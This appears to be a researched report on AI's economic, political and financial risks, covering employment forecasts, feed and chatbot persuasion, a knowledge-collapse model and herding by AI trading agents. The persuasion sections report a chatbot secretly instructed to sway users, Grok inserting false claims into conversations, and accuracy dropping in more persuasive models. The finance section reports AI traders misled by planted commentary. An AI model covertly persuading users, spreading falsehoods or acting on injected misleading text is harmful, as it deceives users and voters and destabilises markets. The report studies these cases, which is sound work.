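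Employers can achieve a fall of about 2 percent a year largely by not replacing people who leave. But of the workers in middle-income countries who move, only 10.8 percent reach technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the terms of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, many of these workers recover most but not all of their income.

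The Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre work, has not followed the global decline in call-centre jobs. The Straits Times reports that the country's contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI makes labour easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle, which may explain the growth. Call-centre jobs could then grow in the Philippines while they decline in richer countries, where the fall began.

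The Philippine figures come from an industry association and cover more than call centres. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of over-ambitious plans. He also points out that hiring might have been even stronger without automation, which an industry total cannot show.

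### What AI can do and what employers have done with it

Employment data show how employers have used AI so far, and they lag behind its abilities. The Remote Labor Index measures those abilities directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

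This does not mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers, let alone 41 percent of employees. The projects are self-contained and done remotely, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, changing instructions or physical work. A client also has to check which results are good enough.

Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client hires the professional after all.

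| AI success rate | Expected cost of trying AI first | Cost of hiring the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $705 | $600 |
| 20% | $600 | $600 |
| 41.3% | $472 | $600 |

If AI's success rate is below 20 percent, the client has no reason to use it and the professional loses nothing. The professional starts to lose work once the rate passes 20 percent, and loses more as it rises. AI could therefore have no visible effect on employment for years, then a rapid one once it becomes reliable enough to be worth trying.

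The payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* end in June 2026, five months before the release of Claude Fable 5.2. They are good evidence that earlier models did not cause mass unemployment, but weak evidence about how current models will affect employment once employers have reorganised work around them.

### What forecasters expect

Most economists who have forecast AI's effects expect it to advance quickly without causing mass unemployment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected predictions about the United States from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records, and the general public. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists gave a 47 percent chance of "moderate" AI progress by 2030 and a 14 percent chance of "rapid" progress. In the rapid case, AI could do years of research in days and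 act as independently as a chief executive.

Taking all possibilities together, the economists expect unemployment to stay around 5 percent until mid-century, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Even if progress is rapid, they expect 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

Those unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one falls from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. The forecasters attribute roughly half of this to AI, which amounts to about 10 million lost jobs. The rest would happen anyway, mainly because the population is ageing.

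The economists are very unsure about this scenario. If progress is rapid, they see a 10 percent chance that participation will fall below 45 percent by 2050. They disagree mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and less about how good AI will become, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Better predictions about the technology would therefore not settle the question. The forecasts also predate the 41.3 percent result, and some respondents might now give rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance.

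A smaller Wall Street Journal survey in June 2026 found a similar division. Of 16 leading economists asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). An economist who expects no net change might still expect a painful transition in which millions of people lose one kind of job while others gain another.

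### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". It says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks it lists include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include much higher living standards. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this transformation and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

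Acemoglu signed the statement, as did Brynjolfsson, one of its organisers. By the end of the week it had nearly 2,000 signatories, ranging from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. People with such different views could all sign because the statement is vague. It contains no forecast of unemployment, no recommendation for a particular law, and no call to slow the rollout of AI.

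Some of the organisers went further in their own comments. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. He said that if people wait for certainty, they will act too late. This precautionary argument depends on the speed of a transition that has not yet shown up in total employment.

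John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers would be acting before they had "any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu answered that AI already has a direction, because companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work.

Basharzad makes the fullest case against the statement in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group. He argues that the predicted effects should already be visible in productivity and employment, that Britain's high youth unemployment results from taxes, benefits and minimum wages, and that nobody has identified a market failure that requires immediate regulation. He would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic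 harm.

He is right that widespread harm has not appeared, but the statement concerns the next ten years, so stable employment in 2026 does not refute it. His explanation for Britain also does not fit the American gap very well, since a general rise in the cost of hiring young people would affect occupations whether or not they are exposed to AI. He cites a claim that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at firms that adopt AI aggressively, but successful firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire.

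The models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas each describe a market failure. Basharzad could reasonably reply that the first implies a gain of only 0.20 percent from intervening, and that nobody has measured the second. The models give a government reasons to prepare income support and retraining, and perhaps to stop subsidising automation, but they do not yet show that it should hold AI back across the whole economy.

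### What a catastrophe would look like in the figures

The American unemployment rate could miss much of the damage from AI. It fell in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because 178,000 people left the labour force. The share of adults in work is a useful second measure. It was 59.3 percent that month, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The table compares both measures with the economists' rapid scenario and two past crises, applying each crisis's peak unemployment rate to today's labour force.

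| | Unemployment | Share of adults in work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| Rapid AI progress, 2030 | 6% | about 55% |
| Rapid AI progress, 2050 | 6% | about 52% |
| Peak of the 2008 crisis | 10% | about 56% |
| Great Depression | 25% | about 46% |

On the second measure, the rapid scenario for 2030 is about as bad as the 2008 crisis, even though unemployment reaches only 6 percent. Part of the decline would come from ageing, so the best measure is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.

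A reasonable threshold for a catastrophe would be unemployment of about 20 percent, or an equally large fall in employment among people aged 25 to 54, within about five years and across many occupations. To reach 20 percent from today's level in that time, the United States would have to lose about 460,000 more jobs a month than it adds. It has gained an average of 71,000 a month this year and 47,000 a month over the last three months. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the three-month pace is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero.

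Job losses can be large and sudden without overwhelming an economy. American unemployment jumped to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, and was back below 4 percent by the end of 2021. Congress extended and increased unemployment benefits within weeks of the closures, and many employers later restored the same jobs. Employers would have no reason to restore jobs that AI does adequately, so recovery from an AI shock would depend on new kinds of jobs appearing.

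## Could AI damage democracy and public knowledge beyond repair?

A government can respond to job losses or lower wages with benefits, retraining or new taxes, even if it notices the harm late, as long as voters can still make it respond. If AI weakens public debate or elections, it also weakens the means by which a country would later regulate AI. If a government uses AI to silence critics, for example, there may be nobody left who can propose a law to stop it. Acemoglu's *Harms of AI* therefore names political uses of AI as prime candidates for precaution.

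The argument applies even if political harm is unlikely, as long as it is possible and would be unusually hard to correct. The essay describes four ways it could happen: feeds that reward misleading content, distrust that discourages political conversation, surveillance, and automation that reduces workers' political power.

### How AI could weaken democratic scrutiny

Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so they favour posts that people will read and share. Acemoglu argues that this rewards false or one-sided content. Suppose a user gains 2 points of satisfaction from sharing a story, loses 8 if it turns out to be false, and loses 1 by checking it first. The user's best choice depends on how likely they think the story is to be false.

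| User's opinion | Chance the user thinks the story is false | Share without checking | Check, then share if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the story | 10% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Has no strong view | 30% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Disagrees with it | 60% | −2.8 | −0.2 |

Users who agree with a false story share it unchecked, users with no strong view check it, and users who disagree ignore it. A platform that tries to maximize sharing will therefore show the story mainly to users who agree with it, who are the least likely to notice that it is false. Better AI makes it easier for the platform to identify these users.

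Distrust can also lead people to share less political news. If a colleague mentions at lunch that the council plans to close a library, you know who is speaking and can ask how they know. Online, the same claim might come from a campaign or a bot. When readers stop believing political messages from people they barely know, users have less reason to post them, so they talk about sport instead. Voters then learn less about what politicians are doing.

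Surveillance matters most where a small elite holds power. In Acemoglu's account, such elites share power when they fear protest. AI that recognises faces and reads messages helps a government find the organisers before a crowd forms, so it fears protest less and has less reason to make concessions. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this, finding that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Acemoglu told the Senate committee that Chinese surveillance and censorship tools appear to be spreading worldwide.

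Automation could weaken workers politically as well as economically. Elites need people to run the railways and factories, so a strike can force them to negotiate. If machines can do the work, workers lose this leverage. Acemoglu points out that British workers won the vote between 1867 and 1928, a period in which trade unions also became legal.

This argument is less convincing for established democracies. Retired people cannot strike, yet they have great political influence because they vote. Automation may threaten democracy there more by angering voters. Acemoglu cites studies finding that the American areas hit hardest by Chinese imports or industrial robots became more polarised and gave more support to extreme candidates.

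### What happened with social media

Social media feeds are the best available precedent, because algorithms have chosen what billions of people read for more than a decade. Researchers working with Meta ran large experiments around the 2020 US election. One gave about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months. Others reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources, or political advertising. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) describes the results as robust null effects on various political attitudes, including polarisation.

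More recent experiments have found effects, mostly small ones. The three in the table all measured affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Users and length | Change to the feed | Main political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, 10 days in 2024 | Much less hostile political content, or somewhat more | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 degrees colder |
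| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, six months in 2024–25 | Five rankings meant to be more constructive | Gap between feelings about the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when switched on; no effect on polarisation |

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile posts up or down in users' feeds. A change of 2 degrees is modest, given that they cut users' exposure by 91 percent for a week. Users reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

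Stray and colleagues note that American polarisation has been rising by about 0.6 degrees a year, so their rankings reversed about two and a half years of that increase. They found no effect on support for political violence. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether people who dislike the other party are more willing to abandon democratic rules, so even a clear effect on polarisation would not prove damage to democracy.

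Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for the null results of 2020. When users of the chronological feed switched to the algorithm, their views on policy and current events became more conservative. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. But users who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off.

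If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments came too late to measure the algorithm's original effect. But only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may respond differently from other users. The result also depends on X's algorithm in 2023, and another platform might push its users in a different direction or have no effect.

### What short experiments cannot detect

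A feed experiment compares people who see different feeds but live in the same country. Suppose an algorithm rewards angry politicians, and their behaviour makes every voter 5 degrees colder towards the other party. If reading the angry posts adds another 2 degrees, the experiment will detect only those 2 degrees. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot measure such wider effects, including changes in what journalists and politicians post. They also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading.

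A few weeks may be too short for some changes to appear. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Experiments also measure averages, but a democracy can fail because of a small minority. A study of 10,000 people might show no change in average support for violence even if a feed persuaded five of them to attack a parliament. Because of these gaps, experiments could miss large harms, but the gaps are not evidence that such harms exist. The same experiments would also miss wider benefits.

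### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections one by one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of such conversations on British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a written message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 percent more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

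They also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. A campaign that wanted only the most persuasive chatbot could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from the same research group, reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions.

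Persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot, which few of them would otherwise do. Velez and his co-authors wanted to know what happens in ordinary use. They were concerned about cases like one in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

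Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no vote for a monthly income of $1,500. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics.

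The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.13 to 0.15 would remain after a month, still around four times the covert effect.

Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be persuasive or steer its users for years.

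A small effect could still decide a close election. If a chatbot reached a fifth of voters and moved 1 percent of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points, more than the 0.24 points by which Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020. But the estimate of 1 point is too imprecise to rule out no effect, and Velez and colleagues would expect opinions to move even less in a prominent election than on basic income, about which few people have firm views.

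### Chatbots as a source of election information

Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21 percent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on an October test in which 14 percent of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

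An outdated polling address from a chatbot could keep someone from voting. But an error rate alone does not show how many voters ask such questions or act on the answers. Elections and voting made up only about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Random errors, unlike a covert campaign, also favour no party unless one party's supporters rely on chatbots more.

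### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated falsehoods are overblown, because demand for misinformation is limited. People who want to read that the other party is corrupt can already find plenty of stories saying so, and new ones would compete for the same readers. Most other people rarely see false news. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 election, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources.

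Partisan loyalty limits the effect further. A review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in American general elections had minimal persuasive effects. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be those who follow it most closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that these people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

This is a strong case against the idea that AI will soon persuade whole electorates to abandon democracy. It applies much less to surveillance, which works whether or not people believe what they read. It may also be weaker where people lack firm party loyalties. Demand could also grow, since people who come to trust a chatbot with their taxes and medical questions may start asking it how to vote.

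AI can help voters too. Acemoglu mentions tools in Taiwan that make government more transparent and let citizens contribute to policy.

### Why people might stop producing public knowledge

Voters also depend on knowledge that nobody has a strong personal reason to produce. When a programmer solves an unusual problem, for example, publishing an explanation of the solution mainly benefits others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that AI could reduce such contributions enough to destroy the shared stock of knowledge.

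In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to understand how bonds work and know when they will need the money. People learn both at once, and the general knowledge they gain later becomes available to everyone. When AI advises people on their own circumstances, they put less effort into learning. General knowledge then declines, because too little is added to replace what goes out of date as the world changes.

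With identical people, the model comes down to two equations:

X′ = 1 / [1 / (X + κe) + Σ²]

e^(α−1) = λ × G(X) × g(s + λe + τ)

X is the precision of general knowledge now, and X′ is its precision in the next period. Learning effort, e, adds κe to this precision, and change in the world (Σ²) reduces it. The second equation sets the cost of a little more effort equal to its personal benefit. G(X) is the chance that general knowledge is accurate enough to use, and g is the slope of G, which gets smaller as people become better informed about their own circumstances. They start with information s, and AI adds τ.

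The table shows the solutions to these equations for one set of invented values (α = 1.2, λ = 5, s = 1, κ = 10 and Σ² = 0.1). Effort figures are multiplied by 10,000 for readability. General knowledge grows when people put in more effort than is needed to maintain it and shrinks when they put in less. Without AI, someone who learns nothing judges their own circumstances correctly 68 percent of the time. Moderate AI raises this to 81 percent and accurate AI to 95 percent.

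| Chance that general knowledge is good enough | Effort needed to maintain it | Effort without AI | Effort with moderate AI | Effort with accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 500 | 1,045 | 254 | almost 0 |
| 68% | 111 | 722 | 116 | almost 0 |
| 38% | 6.4 | 148 | 8.0 | almost 0 |
| 18% | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.17 | almost 0 |

Without AI, general knowledge settles at about 91 percent. With moderate AI, it settles just below 70 percent, but if it falls below a tipping point of about 28 percent, it keeps falling until it disappears. With accurate AI, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level.

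People would welcome the AI at first because, in the example, accurate AI immediately raises the chance of a good decision from 72 to 87 percent. That gain depends on general knowledge from earlier learning, and as this knowledge runs out, the chance falls towards zero. This happens without anyone making a mistake, because each person ignores the value of their learning to everyone else.

### How plausible is a collapse?

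The complete collapse can happen only if people reduce their effort sharply as learning becomes less rewarding. α must be below 1.25, which means that, when little general knowledge is left, a 1 percent fall in the personal reward for learning must reduce effort by more than 4 percent. By comparison, economists usually estimate that working hours change by less than 1 percent when pay changes by 1 percent, although it is easier to stop studying than to stop working. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also stresses that the collapse is conditional and that summaries of the model often omit this.

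If people respond less strongly, AI still reduces public knowledge but does not eliminate it. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, gives professions with mandatory training as an example. A doctor has to learn anatomy whether or not software can make the diagnosis.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes people within a generation are identical and generations never overlap. In reality, older people teach younger ones, and some people enjoy learning for its own sake. A few thousand enthusiasts might be enough to maintain a field's public knowledge.

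The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. This is already untrue in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI adds some new knowledge but cannot fully replace human learning, the stock of general knowledge can still shrink greatly but does not reach zero.

The best data come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024, cited in Acemoglu et al.) found that activity fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. The decline affected experienced users as well as beginners, and the average quality of posts did not change noticeably, so a drop in beginners' repeated questions does not explain all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar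 pattern for Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics that ChatGPT handles well.

These studies support the first step of the argument, that people contribute less in public when they can ask AI in private, but they do not show that programmers know less as a result. A company that trains on millions of private conversations may learn more about programming problems than Stack Overflow recorded, but other people can use that knowledge only through the company's product.

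The number of AI systems people consult may also matter. Using a separate model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

The knowledge-collapse model implies a drastic policy. As the Stone Center explains, a government would first impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents, until public knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, and then permanently cap the accuracy of their advice. Deliberately making medical advice less accurate would harm patients now to prevent a loss that nobody has yet observed. The model also supports a much milder policy of making it easier to pool what people learn, for example through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this always improves welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

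### Which harms could a country reverse?

The political case for precaution depends on irreversibility, which differs greatly between these mechanisms.

| Harm | What a country could undo | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading or hostile feeds | A platform can change its ranking within days | Users' opinions and the accounts they follow |
| Political distrust | Platforms can label or verify sources | Readers may go on doubting genuine news |
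| Covert persuasion by chatbots | A company can remove the instructions, and much of the effect fades | The result of an election already held |
| Wrong voting information | A company can correct the answers | Votes that people failed to cast |
| Less public knowledge | People can start learning and publishing again | Gaps left by retired experts, or a continuing decline below the tipping point |
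| Surveillance of opponents | A new government can dismantle it | The old government may prevent any change of government |
| Less power for workers | Laws can protect voting and union rights | Workers may lack the power to demand such laws |

Regulators have options short of slowing the rollout of chatbots. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. An electoral authority could test the voting information chatbots give before each election. For feeds, Acemoglu suggests taxing digital advertising, which would make holding people's attention less profitable and would not require officials to judge what is true.

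The case for acting in advance is strongest for surveillance, because the government that controls it is also the one that would have to give it up. A democracy could ban police from using facial recognition at protests while its courts and opposition can still enforce the ban. Such a ban would do little for people already living under authoritarian governments, which have no wish to restrain themselves.

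Even a country that loses its democracy can sometimes regain it. In 1989, nine years after shipyard strikes gave rise to the trade union Solidarity, Poland held partly free elections and the communists lost power. But the strikers succeeded because the government needed their work and could not identify and arrest every organiser in time. A government with automated shipyards and facial recognition would have had less reason to negotiate.

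## Could AI systems that are each acceptable cause a crisis together?

A regulator could examine every AI application in a country, find nothing wrong, and still miss a danger that comes from their combined use. Critch and Russell (2023) give a harmless example in *TASRA*. A person whom a chatbot persuades to spend a lunch break in Central Park has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the chatbot give the same advice on the same day, nobody can move, a problem that a trial with one user would not have revealed.

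### What a review of one application misses

Suppose a town has five banks, and each uses a program that wrongly refuses 10 percent of sound loan applications from restaurants. If the programs make their mistakes independently, all five banks will refuse only one sound restaurant in 100,000. If the banks use the same program, they will all refuse the same one in ten. A supervisor who checked each bank separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

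Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. It also cites a proof that sharing an algorithm can leave society worse off even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

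The banks' mistakes can also reinforce themselves. When restaurants close because they cannot borrow, their closures enter the data, and the next version of the model rates restaurants as even riskier. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes a similar loop in housing, where price-prediction algorithms influence the prices they are later trained on.

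If the five banks also depend on one cloud provider, a fault there would stop lending across the town. A restaurant owner who loses a sound business has nobody obvious to sue, because each bank can show that its program meets the usual standard, and the developer did not itself refuse the loan.

### How similar programs could turn a dip into a crash

These effects could cause a crisis fastest in finance, because traders can sell within seconds. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of a bond with $20 million of its own capital and $80 million of borrowed money. A risk program keeps the fund's holdings at no more than five times its capital.

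1. Bad news lowers the bond's price by 2 percent. The fund's holdings fall to $98 million and its capital to $18 million.
2. The program now allows holdings of only $90 million, so the fund sells $8 million of bonds.
3. The sale lowers the price further, which reduces the fund's capital again and forces another sale.

The table shows where the price ends up if every $100 million of sales lowers it by another 1 percent.

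| Funds using the same program | Total fall in price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 6.5% |
| 30 | 14% |

The program is sensible for any one fund because it limits the risk of bankruptcy. But increasing the number of funds using it from 20 to 30 more than doubles the fall, and a review of a single fund would not show this.

Lenders can cause the same spiral. If several banks' models raise their estimates on the same morning of how risky it is to lend to hedge funds, the banks will all ask for their money back, and the funds will all have to sell assets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* mentions the related danger that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

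Such a crisis can happen without AI. American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in one day in October 1987, partly because many investors used similar computer programs that sold as prices fell. AI might make such programs faster and more alike. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), funds that build trading agents on the same few models may get the same signals. Their stop-losses (orders to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level) could then trigger at the same time.

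Exchanges already have a partial defence in circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A halt would interrupt the third step above and give people time to check the news. Circuit breakers help less with bonds and loans, most of which trade outside exchanges.

### Experiments with AI traders

Ross and colleagues tested whether AI traders behave alike. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the fair value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more similar the rest of their trading was. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

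Similarity matters because shared errors do not average out. If σ² is the variance of one trader's error, ρ the average correlation between traders and N their number, the variance of the average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues estimate that a single model's variance is 0.021, of which the second, permanent part is about 0.010.

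| Traders | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The evidence for the link with capability is fairly thin. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market with a single share, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With ordinary market commentary, the AI agents kept the price closer to fair value than the noise traders did. The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the pricing error reached five to seven times its level with noise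 traders alone.

| Model | Orders in the right direction, ordinary commentary | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

The result is less alarming than it sounds. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they follow instructions. Noise traders were unaffected by the false story only because they don't read text. The experiment included no human traders, who might have believed the story too.

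In other experiments, AI agents did not always act alike. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents built on an older model often made different decisions under identical conditions.

But differences between agents do not guarantee a stable market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models and found that markets mixing them could swing widely without an outside shock. Agents that made more money sometimes increased the volatility. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found that model families varied widely, yet its AI markets settled at the right price less reliably than human markets.

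All these results come from simulations. Economists have long measured herding by comparing how often investors buy the same share with how often they would by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied this method to AI agents trading in a live market.

### What financial authorities have found

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, discussed AI agents in November 2026 and warned that they could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its owner wanted, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, a savings agent serves its owner well by moving money out of a bank at the first bad rumour, but a million agents doing this could cause a bank run. Even without such agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried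 to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

The committee believes the use of such agents in systemically important functions is still limited. In an October survey of British financial firms, 80 percent of those that completed it used agents to support decisions that people controlled. The share fell to 46 percent for agents that act within set restrictions, 22 percent for those with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent for those with broad autonomy. The committee also said questions remain about who is liable when an automated transaction goes wrong.

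In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to improve risk management and make markets more liquid, but also to make them faster and more opaque. Investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds took more than a year.

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system for the G20 countries, sets out 12 practices for using AI responsibly in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). They are mainly for the boards and senior managers of individual institutions, and are not intended as a binding standard. A bank that follows them should be safer, but every bank could follow all 12 and still hold the same bonds on the advice of the same model.

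Central banks have begun to study directly how AI systems behave together. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market, run by the Bank for International Settlements with British and German central bankers, in which AI agents manage portfolios. The project aims partly to find out what makes the agents act alike and whether they amplify stress. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that a committee of the British Parliament had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank of England denied. Because the simulation is a form of lab learning, it cannot show which positions real funds will hold in the next shock.

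### The AI investment boom

AI could also cause a financial crisis if the companies building it have borrowed more than they can repay. Large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

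Anthropic alone has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. But quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. If revenue doubled twice more from its current level, the commitments would equal a little over three years of revenue.

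A shortfall at one company could spread to others that count on its payments as income. Suppose an AI company agrees to rent a data centre for ten years. The owner borrows against the lease, and a pension fund buys the debt. If customers then spend less on AI than expected, the AI company may be unable to pay the rent, the owner may default, and the pension fund may have to sell other assets to raise cash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", and warns that it makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others.

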